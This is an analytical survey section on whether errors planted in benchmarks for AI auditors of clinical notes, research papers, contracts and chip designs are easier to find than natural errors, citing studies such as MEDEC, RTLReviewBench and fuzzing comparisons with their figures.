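Annotators with medical backgrounds made 3,360 of the texts from multiple-choice questions in medical exams. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, for the diagnosis or the best next step. The annotators first discarded questions that were ambiguous or had mistakes in their answers. They then wrote the right answer into the description to make a correct text and a wrong answer to make a faulty one.

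The other 488 texts are real notes from hospitals in the University of Washington system. Four medical students altered 244 of them, replacing a medical term in each with a similar but wrong one. Software suggested some of the replacements, but the students made the final choice. They also had to justify each error and make sure it contradicted at least two other parts of the note.

That rule means a reader can detect the error from the note alone, but it may make the error unlike a natural one. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses pneumonia will usually order the tests and drugs for pneumonia, and much of the note will then agree with the mistake. But when a student plants an error by changing only the diagnosis, the rest of the note still describes the right one. The benchmark also assumes that the 244 unaltered notes are correct, although the doctors who wrote them may have made mistakes.

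The exam questions cause a different difficulty, because a wrong answer is sometimes just a worse choice than the right one. In one text, a woman with heartburn and signs of anaemia has a test for hidden blood in her stool. The answer key lists the test as an error and referral for an endoscopy as the correction. Ben Abacha and colleagues had two doctors check the texts for errors without seeing the key. For this text, one proposed a test for a virus linked to cervical cancer, and the other marked the text as correct. Across the texts they read, one doctor agreed with the key on whether there was an error 80% of the time, and the other 72%. Some of their disagreements with the key were presumably oversights, but cases like this one suggest that others were reasonable.

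Ben Abacha and colleagues chose their five types of error, including wrong diagnoses and wrong drugs, from the most common types of exam question. Examiners choose questions to test medical knowledge, so common question types are a poor guide to the errors that occur in notes. For example, "wrong causal organism" suits an exam better than a clinic where few notes name an organism.

*ContractScrub* tests how well AI models do the final check of a contract, which looks for faults such as misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent language. Experienced lawyers prepared its contracts by hand to cover a range of error types. Only one of the models tested had an average recall above 60%.

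In *SciReview*, experts write both the research text and the errors. A specialist plants a small number of conceptual mistakes in each text and explains why each is wrong. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could confirm by looking up a fact, and false statements that can't be checked against the rest of the text. According to a second description of *SciReview*, a changed definition also doesn't count as an error if the passage stays consistent with it. This excludes cases where the specialist knows what the text used to say but a reader would have no reason to object.

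GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified an attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule. Such a strict rule is fairer here than with a stranger's paper, because the specialist knows the text and can explain what belongs in it. But it still assumes that the specialist made no accidental mistakes, since a good auditor that reported one could have its whole attempt disqualified for a false alarm.

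A collection can also combine natural and planted errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of questions and long solutions, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. It is meant for research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly. Some of the flawed solutions are ordinary model failures. For others, the researchers asked a model to introduce a flaw, and experts then reviewed the result and sometimes rewrote it. The researchers concentrated on flaws serious enough to make the final answer wrong. A wrong answer helps to establish that the solution contains an error, but this focus leaves out flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

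### Blind comparisons with real cases

An expert who knows that every document is artificial may look for faults or be generous to a colleague's work. Mixing in unlabelled real cases gives the ratings a baseline. In *AEGIS*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this with forged images for a test of whether AI systems can recognise AI-generated pictures in scientific papers.

The researchers used 25 image generators to forge whole figures or alter parts of genuine ones, and reviewers discarded 29% of the results. Five experts then rated 200 images on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. These included every documented case of real misconduct with AI-generated images that the researchers had found.

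| What the experts rated | Real misconduct | Forged for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Visual realism | 3.86 | 4.21 |
| Plausible structure | 3.98 | 4.09 |
| Resemblance to known misconduct | 4.18 | 4.15 |
| Overall credibility | 4.05 | 4.19 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their forgeries are reasonably close to real misconduct, but they found only three documented cases of it: two retracted papers and one under public discussion. However carefully five experts rate those images, their ratings can't show what other forgeries look like. The sample also excludes forgeries that nobody detected, so the real images may have scored lower for realism because they came from less skilful forgers.

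The higher score is also a slightly odd success, because experts would give perfect imitations the same score as the real cases, apart from chance. A consistent difference in either direction could help a machine tell the benchmark's images from the real ones.

An older experiment had plenty of natural errors for comparison. In *Wronging a Right*, Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018) trained a translation program to add language learners' mistakes to correct English, producing sentences such as "She promissed to turn over a new leaf" as training material for grammar checkers. To see whether the mistakes looked human, they mixed 50 generated sentences with 50 that real learners had written and asked one person to pick out the artificial ones. They ran this test once for each of their three ways of generating sentences.

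In the first set, the judge flagged 16 sentences and was right about 13, a precision of 81% and a recall of 26%. In the third set, the judge flagged 14 and was right about 7, no better than guessing. Kasewa and colleagues take this to mean that most of the sentences were indistinguishable from real ones. But they had asked the judge to flag a sentence only when confident, which would lower recall even if many of the unflagged sentences looked suspicious.

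The generated sentences also differed from real ones as a group. Among errors that involved a particular part of speech, 35% to 43% of the generated ones were in nouns, compared with 13% of the learners' own. Spelling mistakes made up 11% of the learners' errors but 1% to 4% of the generated ones. Kasewa and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the people who labelled the two sets may explain some of this. Still, a judge who reads one sentence at a time cannot notice that a collection has too many noun errors, because each one may be believable on its own.

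### What an expert's approval leaves open

The projects differ in what they asked of their experts, and in some cases the method of planting answered a question instead.

| Project | Is it really an error? | Is the document plausible? | Would the error occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIReg-Bench* | Three legal experts per excerpt | The same experts | Not asked separately |
| Rao and colleagues | Not asked separately | One clinician, for 100 reports | The same clinician |
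| Ben Abacha and colleagues | The annotators who planted it | Real notes and exam cases | Not asked separately |
| *ContractScrub* | The lawyers who crafted the contracts | Lawyers crafted the contracts | Left to the lawyers |
| *SciReview* | The specialist who planted it | A specialist wrote the text | Left to the specialist |
| Recchia and colleagues | Experts | Solutions to hard questions | Some errors arose naturally |
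| Zhang and colleagues | Known from the forging | Five experts, blind | The same experts |
| Kasewa and colleagues | A program marked the changed words | One judge, blind | The same judge |

None of these answers shows that a planted error is as hard for a machine to find as a natural one. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, people correctly judged whether an image was genuine, partly forged or wholly forged 44% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 66% of the time, so the forgeries that impressed the experts were easier for that model than for people. People did better than the best model, 68% to 60%, at naming the kind of edit in a marked area, and expert opinion could not have predicted which task would favour the machines.

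Supporters can reply that experts are there to remove implausible errors, like the breathing tube with leads in the heart, not to measure difficulty. Such errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, so even a rough estimate of how many remain is useful. Suppose 17% of the planted errors are implausible, and an auditor finds all of those and 60% of the plausible ones. Its measured recall will be 0.17 × 100% + 0.83 × 60%, or about 67%. The implausible errors have raised recall by seven points, but the test is still usable. This calculation doesn't correct for the plausible errors, which could still be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Testing that requires a matched comparison.

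Small samples are the easiest weakness to fix. A tester needs roughly 600 reports, instead of 100, to estimate a share of about 83% to within three percentage points. The legal experts rated all 120 short excerpts in *AIReg-Bench*, which was expected to take 120 hours. Rating every item also lets users drop those with low scores, whereas a sample only gives an estimate of how many bad ones remain.

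Independent experts are harder to find. The person who judged 33 of 40 planted errors valid for Nguyen and colleagues was one of the researchers, and some of the lawyers who rated the compliance documents had helped to improve the prompts. Such people know what the planted errors are meant to achieve, so they are good at spotting failed edits but may be too ready to accept successful ones as realistic. Blind ratings by outside experts would be more convincing, but a blind comparison needs real cases, and testers often turn to expert approval because they have so few.

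Not knowing how often each type of error occurs matters less if the tester reports recall for each type separately. Anyone who knows the mix of errors in their own records can then calculate overall recall. If an auditor finds 90% of typos and 40% of wrongly negated findings, its recall is 65% when the two are equally common and 45% when nine in ten errors are wrongly negated findings. Someone other than the experts can supply these proportions, but the calculation can include only the types that the experts thought to plant. Experts are less likely to overlook a type if they study real failures before listing the types, as the radiologists did with marked-up AI reports.

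## Whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, cite a study in which GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors planted in radiology reports. GPT-4 found 65% of the natural errors in the Chinese hospital reports that Zhou and colleagues collected. Planting may not explain the whole 18-point gap, because the studies also differ in language, hospital, prompt and mix of errors. Reweighting the natural errors to match the mix of error types in one planted set raises the 65% to about 71%.

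A matched comparison changes only the origin of the error. Ideally, the tester has three versions of one document: a correct one, one with an error that arose in ordinary work, and one with a planted error. The same auditor reads each version separately, with the same prompt, and the tester applies the same rule to judge whether it found the error.

The tester needs the correct version because an auditor's recall also rises when it flags more texts, whether or not they contain errors. Fox and colleagues tested one auditor on a set of clinical texts with two prompts, identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete. The longer prompt raised recall from 88% to 97% but also raised the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%, and the auditor became no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. If a tester had used one prompt for planted errors and the other for natural errors,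 the difference in prompts alone would have produced a nine-point gap in recall.

It is less obvious whether the types of error should match too. Comparing planted wrong doses with natural ones shows whether the two are equally hard to find. But planted errors may also be easier to find overall because testers plant the easy types, and a comparison within each type would hide that. A hospital choosing an auditor needs to know the total difference in difficulty, while someone building a benchmark also needs to know how much of it comes from the choice of types. Most available comparisons measure only the total difference.

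### Three versions of 42 chip designs

*RTLReviewBench* comes closest to the ideal test. Chip designers describe circuits as modules written in languages such as Verilog, and a specification sets out what each module should do. The auditor reads the specification and one module, then judges whether the module is correct or buggy without being able to run it.

The natural bugs came from modules that Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of language models, had tried to write from the specifications. The researchers kept an attempt if it compiled but failed a simulation that the correct version passed. The advantage over benchmarks of withdrawn papers and corrected reports is that nobody had to notice a bug by reading, so the answer key could include bugs that every human reader would miss.

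A program created each planted bug by making one small change to a correct module, such as reversing a comparison or making a number one too large. The benchmark has both a natural and a planted bug for 42 designs. Twelve language models read every version, which gives 504 verdicts on each kind.

| | Natural bugs | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the twelve models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
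| Missed when Llama 3.3 70B is left out | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| Correct version wrongly rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models missed three times as many natural bugs as planted ones. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest, accounts for nine of the 28 natural misses, but the ratio is slightly larger without it. Ten of the twelve missed more natural bugs than planted ones. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one planted bug and no natural ones.

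The rejection rates in the bottom row are close because both comparisons use the same correct module. The difference between them shows how much the answers vary when a model reads the same module twice, not any effect of planting. It is about seven verdicts in 504, compared with 19 for the missed bugs.

Recall is 94.4% for natural bugs and 98.2% for planted ones, a small difference that matters more when the planted test is used to estimate how many bugs remain. Suppose a design team's code contains 100 natural bugs, and an auditor with these rates finds about 94 of them. The seeding formula from the 1970s would put the total at about 96, which is nearly right, but it would also suggest that two bugs remain when there are really about six. That threefold underestimate matters to someone deciding whether a chip is ready for manufacture.

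### How firm the chip result is

The researchers report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. That calculation treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent, but twelve models read each bug, so one unusually deceptive natural bug could account for up to 12 of the 28 misses. With only 42 natural bugs, the result is less certain than the calculation implies. No individual model shows a statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the two sets after correction for the number of models tested.

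A gap between natural and planted bugs would also have been hard to detect in several models. GPT-4.1 called 43% to 48% of the correct modules buggy, and a model that rejects so many correct modules will catch many bugs without understanding them. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to give its reasons before its verdict, it rejected far fewer correct modules in the main set of 114 designs, but it missed 8.8% of bugs instead of 1.8%. They did not repeat the comparison of natural and planted bugs with this prompt, and the gap could well be different when models are less inclined to reject.

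Another limitation is that a verdict of "buggy" counted as a find regardless of the reason given. In the main set, the researchers checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, and 94% named the real defect. Llama did much worse, calling 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explaining the defect in only 41%. The researchers did not check explanations for the planted bugs. A flipped comparison may be easier to explain than a fault in the logic of a whole module, in which case requiring a correct explanation would widen the gap.

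The gap between planted and natural bugs also depends on which kinds of bugs are planted. In the full planted set, which has 50 designs and six kinds of change, the models missed 10 of 600 bugs. Six of those misses involved swapping the two outcomes of an "if this, then A, otherwise B" expression. The models missed 5.0% of these swaps, close to the 5.6% for natural bugs, but only 0.8% of the other planted bugs. A benchmark made entirely of such swaps might have shown almost no gap. The counts are small, but they suggest that the threefold ratio applies to this mix of changes and not to planted bugs in general.

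Language models produced all 42 natural bugs. The bugs count as natural because nobody planted them for a test, and an auditor of AI-written code will meet bugs like them. But human engineers may make different mistakes, and the comparison includes none of their mistakes. The main set has 17 bugs from human engineers, but the engineers inserted them on purpose. The modules are also short, at no more than 134 lines.

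### Six bugs that were not bugs

The researchers nearly reported a much larger problem with natural bugs. On their original set of 120 designs, the twelve models missed 118 bugs. After running the models, the researchers inspected cases in which the buggy module had differed only slightly from the correct one in simulation, and found that six of the supposed bugs were not bugs. In three, the simulator had recorded a difference at the very start, before the circuit had properly begun to work. In the other three, the code had the same logic as the correct version but included an artificial delay that made its output lag behind the test's clock.

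The models had correctly accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, but the answer key counted each acceptance as a missed bug. These acceptances made up half of all the misses. Removing the six modules lowered the share of missed bugs from 8.2% to 4.3%.

The mislabelled modules had also created the false impression that one code generator's bugs were especially hard to find. Most models missed 30% to 50% of its ten bugs, but three of those were the modules with delays. Nine of the twelve models found all of the other seven.

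Mistakes in the answer key can distort any comparison of planted and natural errors, because they are likely to be more common among natural errors, where the tester relies on a simulator, a reader or an author's note. If an auditor correctly passes a document that the key lists as faulty, the pass is scored as a miss, and natural errors look harder to find than they are. Two of the six designs also had a planted version and would otherwise have entered the matched comparison, where they could have added up to 24 false misses to the 28 real ones.

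### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

Teo and colleagues tested the same four review systems on planted and natural errors in research papers. They planted 1,164 contradictions, each in a different paper. The natural errors came from 211 papers in WithdrarXiv-Check that their authors had withdrawn, citing a critical error. *Beyond Imitation* concludes that every system did worse on the natural errors than on the planted ones.

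For the withdrawn papers, an LLM judge compared each review with the author's comment. The review had to mention exactly the same problem under the strict rule, but a similar problem was enough under the lenient rule.

| Review system | Planted, main claims only | Planted, all | Withdrawn, lenient | Withdrawn, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | 73.4% | 41.0% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
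| LLM-Review | 14.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| AgentReview | 14.8% | 6.0% | 18.5% | 5.7% |

The scores support the conclusion for Multi-Layered Review, the researchers' own system, and for LLM-Review, but not for AI Reviewer or AgentReview. Under the lenient rule, the latter two found a larger share of the natural errors than of the planted ones, even when the planted errors contradicted a paper's main claims. Under the strict rule, AI Reviewer also did better on withdrawn papers than on the full set of planted errors.

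For Multi-Layered Review, the size of the gap depends on which planted errors are counted and how many reviews each paper received. The score for withdrawn papers was 26%. The fairest comparison is probably with planted contradictions of main claims, since an error serious enough to make an author withdraw a paper is more likely to resemble one of those than a wrong experimental setting. Four reviews found 73% of these contradictions, and a single review found 61%. A single review found 28% of all planted contradictions. If each withdrawn paper received only one review, the gap would be 35 points for main claims and about two points for the full set.

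The papers also come from different fields. The planted errors are in papers from AI conferences, the kind of paper these systems were built to review, while half of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and only 31 of the 211 are in computer science. Multi-Layered Review also did worse on longer papers. Under the lenient rule, it matched 32% of the comments on papers of up to ten pages, but only 14% of those on papers of 21 to 30 pages. The system caps the main text at ten pages, and in this test the researchers left out the component that summarises the appendix, so the text it received may not have included some of the errors in the longer papers.

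Teo and colleagues break down the results by field and length, so more similar papers can be compared. Nine of the withdrawn papers are in computer science and no longer than ten pages. Multi-Layered Review matched the author's comment on six of them (67%) under the lenient rule, about the same as its score on planted contradictions of main claims. Under the strict rule, it matched two. Nine papers are far too few for a firm estimate, but the large overall gap becomes very uncertain when the papers being compared are more alike.

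The scoring could also create a gap. For a planted contradiction, the judge was given the original and altered paragraphs, which showed exactly what was wrong. For a withdrawn paper, it was given only the author's comment and an instruction to answer "no" unless certain. One comment attributed the withdrawal to "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system's review had objected that the proof depended on two lemmas, including Lemma 9, "whose correctness is not convincingly established". The strict judge gave no credit. That may be fair, since doubting a lemma is easier than finding the flaw in it, but the comment is too brief to show whether the system had found the real problem. The lenient rule can give too much credit, because a review that raises many doubts has more chances to resemble the comment.

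### Constructed commissions and medical exam errors

Fox and colleagues compared their own set of 202 clinical notes containing a constructed error of commission with a sample from *MEDEC*, where annotators with medical training inserted errors into clinical texts. People sometimes treat the first kind of error as artificial and the second as realistic. The auditor used the same language model and basic method on both sets. It scored each text eight times from 0 to 10 for faithfulness and completeness, then averaged the results after limiting the effect of extreme scores.

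The measure is again the share of pairs in which the faulty text scores lower than its correct version. A tie counts as half, and guessing would give about 0.5. The auditor got 0.939 on the constructed commissions, equivalent to ordering about 190 of the 202 pairs correctly. On *MEDEC* it got 0.827, or about 129 of 156.

The auditor had a different task on each set, so this result is weak evidence that errors made by medically trained people are harder to find than those a benchmark builder constructs. For constructed commissions, the auditor had the transcript of the consultation. If the patient said that a pain began on Tuesday and the note gives Friday, the auditor can find the mistake without knowing any medicine. The *MEDEC* texts have no transcript, and the prompt had a line stating this in its place. To find a wrong diagnosis there, the auditor must work out from the symptoms and test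 results that another diagnosis fits better.

Disputed labels may have lowered the *MEDEC* score further, because the two doctors who checked its texts often disagreed with the answer key. An auditor would probably also struggle to rank a pair when the "error" is a defensible clinical choice.

Somebody chose and planted every error in both sets for a test, so neither set is natural. Fox and colleagues used *MEDEC* to check that their auditor could detect wrong statements in texts from outside their own benchmark, and the result serves that purpose. It also shows that two sets of planted errors can differ by 0.11 on the same measure, so a gap of that size between a planted set and a natural one need not come from the planting.

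### Radiology reports that failed quality control

The study by Shen and colleagues is one of the few in which natural errors seem easier to find than planted ones. Experts planted errors in emergency radiology reports from one Chinese hospital. They named the wrong side of the body, for example, misspelled a term or left a finding described earlier in the report out of the conclusion. The set with natural errors has 50 reports that failed quality control at two other hospitals and 50 that passed. DeepSeek-R1 read both sets with the same prompt, which included six example reports.

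It found 54 of the 64 planted errors (84%) and 95% of the 60 errors in the reports that had failed quality control. These results seem to allow only a rough comparison, because the two sets came from different hospitals with different report templates. People had also already noticed the problems in the failed reports, so that set was more likely to include errors that are easy to see. According to the study's statistical methods, the measurements included only artificially introduced errors. That cannot be true of the second set if its errors are the ones that made the reports fail. The statement may apply only to the first set, but the paper is unclear.

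The radiologists' scores give a rough check on whether the second set was simply easier. Two fully qualified but less senior radiologists found 70% and 69% of the planted errors, and two trainees found 53% and 52%. On the second set, a different radiologist at the same level as the first pair found 72%, and a different trainee found 62%. These scores are consistent with the second set being slightly easier for everyone, but with so few readers, the differences could just reflect who took part.

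Chance could explain much of the model's gap too, since the gap amounts to ten missed errors against about three. Such scores can also be unstable. In the same study, without example reports in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 51% of all 127 planted errors but 61% of the 64 in a randomly chosen half of the faulty reports. That difference is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between the planted set and the failed reports. Adding the six examples to the prompt raised the score on the same 64 errors to 84%, an increase about twice the size of that gap.

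Shen and colleagues also ran the model on 800 ordinary reports that had not yet had a final review. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of those. Precision was therefore 57%, but recall could not be calculated without a complete list of the errors in the 800 reports. The results also suggest how the planted errors differed from natural ones. Confusing left and right was the most common planted error (18 of 64) but the least common confirmed natural error (6 of 117). Omissions made up 19% of the planted errors and 48% of the natural ones. The natural figures cover only errors that the model found, so the true mix may differ.

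### Fifty known bugs that no program found

Software security has an older and much starker comparison. A fuzzer is a program that runs other software on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Researchers comparing fuzzers have the same problem as people testing AI auditors, since nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. In 2016, a system called LAVA offered a way around this by automatically inserting large numbers of bugs.

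Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 altered programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the underlying programs also had publicly reported natural bugs, 50 in all. In the packet analyser tcpdump, the fuzzers together found 59 of 76 planted bugs and none of the 28 natural ones. In the database SQLite, they found 24 of 56 planted bugs and none of the 18 natural ones. In one altered version of "file", which identifies file types, they found all 72 planted bugs and none of the four natural ones.

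This comparison uses the same program and fuzzers for both kinds of bug, and the gap is too large to be reasonably explained by chance. Two features of the test may still have widened it. First, the researchers compiled the programs without the extra checks that turn subtle memory errors into visible crashes, because the planted bugs cause crashes without those checks. Some natural bugs do not, so a fuzzer could in principle have triggered one without a visible sign. Second, the natural bugs had survived in released versions of widely used software, so developers had presumably already removed many easier ones, a problem Farr described in the 1980s.

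Some fuzzers had difficulty finding the planted bugs. Many of these bugs crash the program only when part of the input matches a particular number. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs in one set of runs. When the researchers gave it a list of numbers taken from the program, it found 655. A tester who ran AFL without the list would have thought the planted bugs were extremely hard to find. Bundt and colleagues found that newer planting methods produced harder bugs, but that these were still much easier to find than natural ones.

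The fuzzing result cannot predict the gap for an AI auditor, because fuzzers execute programs while language models read code and documents. It does show that a field can rely on planted errors for years while its tools improve mainly at finding those errors. The earlier experiment on Pascal programs found instead that planted and natural errors overlapped in difficulty, but it also used a particular method of planting errors.

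### Errors modelled on real ones

Results from TableEG (2025) are evidence that planted errors are not easier to find just because they are planted. TableEG is a language model trained on real errors in tables, such as wrong or badly formatted entries, to produce similar ones. Programs that detect errors in tables score about the same on TableEG's errors as on real ones.

This is the strongest support for the view that testers can close the gap by planting better errors. However, the method needs a good supply of real errors to learn from, and many testers plant errors because they lack one. If the real errors are only those that somebody noticed, the imitations may have the same bias. Tables also have a regular structure that clinical notes and proofs lack. Similar average scores do not guarantee that the planted and real errors are equally hard for a different detector, such as a language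 model reading the whole table and its supporting documents.

### The comparisons side by side

The two studies that tested planted and natural errors in the same designs or programs both found the planted ones easier to find. One involves short pieces of code and mistakes by language models, and the other involves fuzzers. For clinical notes, accounts and research papers, where people most often propose to use AI auditors, the comparisons change several things at once and their results conflict.

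| Study | What stayed the same | Gap | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RTLReviewBench* | Models, prompt, designs, correct versions and scoring | Models missed 5.6% of natural bugs and 1.8% of planted ones | Only 42 designs; language models wrote all the natural bugs; result depends on the kinds of planted change |
| Teo and colleagues | Review systems | Best system found 73% of planted contradictions of main claims and matched 26% or 16% of withdrawal comments; two other systems did better on withdrawn papers under the lenient rule | Different fields and lengths; vague comments; different scoring; possibly different numbers of reviews |
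| Fox and colleagues | Language model, basic method and measure | 0.939 on constructed commissions and 0.827 on *MEDEC* | Both sets planted; only one had a transcript; some *MEDEC* labels open to dispute |
| Shen and colleagues | Model, prompt and general kind of report | 84% of planted errors found and 95% of errors in reports that failed quality control | Different hospitals; people had already noticed the second set of errors; unclear scoring; small numbers |
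| Bundt and colleagues | Fuzzers and underlying programs | Most planted bugs found in three programs, and none of 50 natural ones | Settings suited to planted bugs; natural bugs had survived earlier testing; fuzzers do not read documents |
| TableEG | Detection programs | Scores about the same on generated and real errors | Needs real errors to learn from; covers only tables |

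## What makes a planted error easy or hard to find

In *RTLReviewBench*, language models missed hardly any planted bugs except those a program had made by swapping the two outcomes of a condition, which they missed almost as often as natural bugs. Testers therefore influence an auditor's recall by how they choose and write the errors, often without meaning to. Clumsy editing can make an error easy to find, and a more careful tester can fix that. Other causes, such as whether the auditor has anything to check the error against, also affect natural errors.

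### Traces of the edit

Teo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, the writing in 50 of the contradictions that GPT-4.1 had added to research papers. The raters found that 34% of the contradictions broke the flow from sentence to sentence and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. An auditor might flag a disjointed paragraph because it reads oddly, without comparing it with the rest of the paper.

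The error itself may cause some of the broken flow. If one sentence says a method needs more computation and the next praises its efficiency, a reviewer ought to notice the contradiction. Teo and colleagues point out that a contradiction may disrupt a passage's flow even when a person writes it. Ratings of unaltered paragraphs from the same papers would help to interpret the 34%, since published research doesn't always flow well either.

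*Beyond Imitation* argues that such traces should make the test easier, so the low scores of the older review systems are still a bad sign. That argument is reasonable for low scores but less reassuring for comparisons between two systems, because one may be better at noticing odd prose and no better at checking claims. A trace can also distract an auditor from the error. An auditor that calls a paragraph confusing has found the right place but gets no credit unless it identifies the contradiction.

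A simple control can expose artefacts. The tester shows the auditor only the altered paragraph and, in a separate run, only the original. If the evidence against the planted claim is elsewhere in the paper, the auditor should flag both at about the same rate, because it has no fair way to tell which is wrong. If it instead flags 45 of 100 altered paragraphs and 15 of 100 originals, something in the altered paragraphs is revealing many of the errors, and recall on the full papers will overstate how well the auditor checks claims. The control does not suit errors that a reader can recognise from the paragraph alone, such as a sum that doesn't add up.

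Fox and colleagues came close to this control by running their auditor on the *MEDEC* texts, which have no transcript to check against. The auditor still did well at telling faulty texts from correct ones. But a wrong diagnosis conflicts with the symptoms described in the same text, so the auditor could have done this using medical knowledge alone. A cleaner test would withhold the transcript and use constructed errors that can be found only by checking against it.

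Measuring perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model, takes less work. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, describe HaluReal, a set of short factual texts in English and Chinese in which language models changed names, dates and other details. In Chinese, perplexity averaged 16.74 for altered texts and 16.67 for clean ones. In English, the averages were 12.14 and 11.05. The researchers consider these close enough to suggest that the changes left no visibly unnatural traces. But the English average is about 10% higher for altered texts, twice the rise that the filter in *LegalWiz* allows for a contradiction within one document. Part of the increase may come from the false facts. If a model's training data often mentions where a band comes from, naming the wrong city will raise perplexity however natural the sentence is, so perplexity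 cannot distinguish unnatural wording from a false fact.

Deleting text can leave traces in what remains. When Fox and colleagues cut a clause about vomiting from one clinical note, the remaining text read "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling." They repaired the punctuation, but 57 of 277 attempts to delete all or part of a fact failed at least partly because the note no longer read naturally.

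### Absurd, blatant and subtle errors

An error can also be easy to find because it is absurd. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (*When Auditors Fabricate*, 2026) planted three errors in each of 150 research papers on supply chains and medicine. One was a misspelling, such as "buisness". Another reversed a claim, for example by changing "improvements" to "deteriorations". The third was absurd, most often replacing "supply chain" with "dolphin choir". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in some of the papers.

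In the runs with one paper or a small batch, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases (75%), 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 misspellings (50% each). The researchers conclude that the model most often misses plausible errors. However, with 12 errors of each kind, the gap is only three errors, and a misspelling such as "buisness", which a spellchecker would catch, is not plausible in the way that a reversed claim is. Results also varied considerably between papers, with the model finding 15 of 21 errors in a batch on supply chains and 3 of 9 in a medical batch.

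Parekh and colleagues gave a model papers as web links, and it missed three absurd phrases, including "dolphin choir" in a paper on logistics. The model may never have read the pages containing them, since it would probably have noticed phrases so out of place. When the researchers moved to six batches of eight papers, the model found only 4 of 144 errors and reported absurdities, such as a "telepathic squirrel", that were in none of the papers. The researchers describe this as a collapse under a larger workload, but the model had just managed a batch of seven, so one extra paper is an unlikely cause. A failure to open the links would explain the result better, though the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations. If the model didn't read the text, its recall can't be used to judge which errors are hard to find.

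Zubeldia and colleagues graded the severity of their planted errors before running any auditors. They made three altered copies of each paper and planted one error of each type in every copy, varying the severity so that each type appeared once at each level across the three copies.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A slightly misquoted value | A method attributed to the wrong source | The reverse of what the cited paper concluded |
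| Numbers | A second decimal place that differs between abstract and text | Two digits swapped | Percentages that add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | The wrong sign on a minor term | The wrong operator | An equation whose units cannot match |
| General | A typo | Methods that disagree with the results | An abstract that contradicts the paper |

Recall also rose from subtle to blatant errors within most types of error, and the systems ranked in much the same order at every level. The two weakest, small models trained on conference reviews, missed over 95% of even the blatant errors.

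This supports using the grades as a rough guide to difficulty within each type of error. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that the same grade may not mean the same difficulty in different types, and the table suggests this is because errors are graded subtle for different reasons. A typo counts as subtle because it does little harm, although it may be the easiest error on the list to see. A reviewer who notices it may not bother to report it. A wrong sign on a minor term is subtle because finding it can mean redoing the derivation.

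HaluReal also grades errors as obvious, moderate or subtle, mainly by how far each change departs from the truth. In one example graded obvious, the Israeli music duo Red Axes, formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv, becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik. Every change is large, but a reader who has never heard of Red Axes has little reason to doubt any of them.

The subtle example is about a popular song from the 1940s. It changes one of the songwriters and slightly alters a year, a release date, a catalogue number and a count of weeks. It also adds an invented magazine article that credits the song's long success to its "unique modulation". That explanation might seem odd even to an auditor with no information about the song.

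In HaluReal, an auditor can get credit for detection by saying that the text contains an error somewhere, and the subtle text has six errors to notice while the obvious one has three. For passages from Wikipedia, Qiu and colleagues set the number of changes separately from the grade and combined the two at random. A subtle text with many changes could therefore be easier to flag than an obvious text with one. Because the designer's label describes only the change, an auditor has to be tested to find out how hard the text is for it.

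### The auditor's knowledge and evidence

The same type of error can be harder to find in one field than in another. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 45 citation errors in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine learning papers. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the astrophysics errors and 58% of the machine learning errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better in machine learning.

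The researchers' own reviewer, Skepthical, fetches and reads each cited paper before judging the claim. Its recall was similar in the two fields, at 47% and 53%, but it had a large lead in astrophysics and none in machine learning. The researchers suggest two reasons. General knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the errors in machine learning, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of those in astrophysics. The models' knowledge of the machine learning literature also seemed better, since they found more of the errors that should have required reading the cited paper.

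Access to evidence helps only if the auditor uses it. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and fetch papers, was allowed to fetch cited papers in the astrophysics test but never did. It wrote short programs to check calculations, and with the long prompt it found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model in a single reading without tools. Qiu and colleagues also tested five Qwen3 models and found that web search results improved detection, especially for the weaker models.

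How hard an error is to find therefore depends on the auditor and the sources it has. A tester may describe a citation as "subtly wrong" in the answer key, but an auditor that remembers the cited paper faces a different task from one that has to look it up. The difficulty of finding natural errors also depends on what the auditor knows. A benchmark built from famous papers could overstate recall on a company's internal reports, which no model has seen.

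### Missing facts

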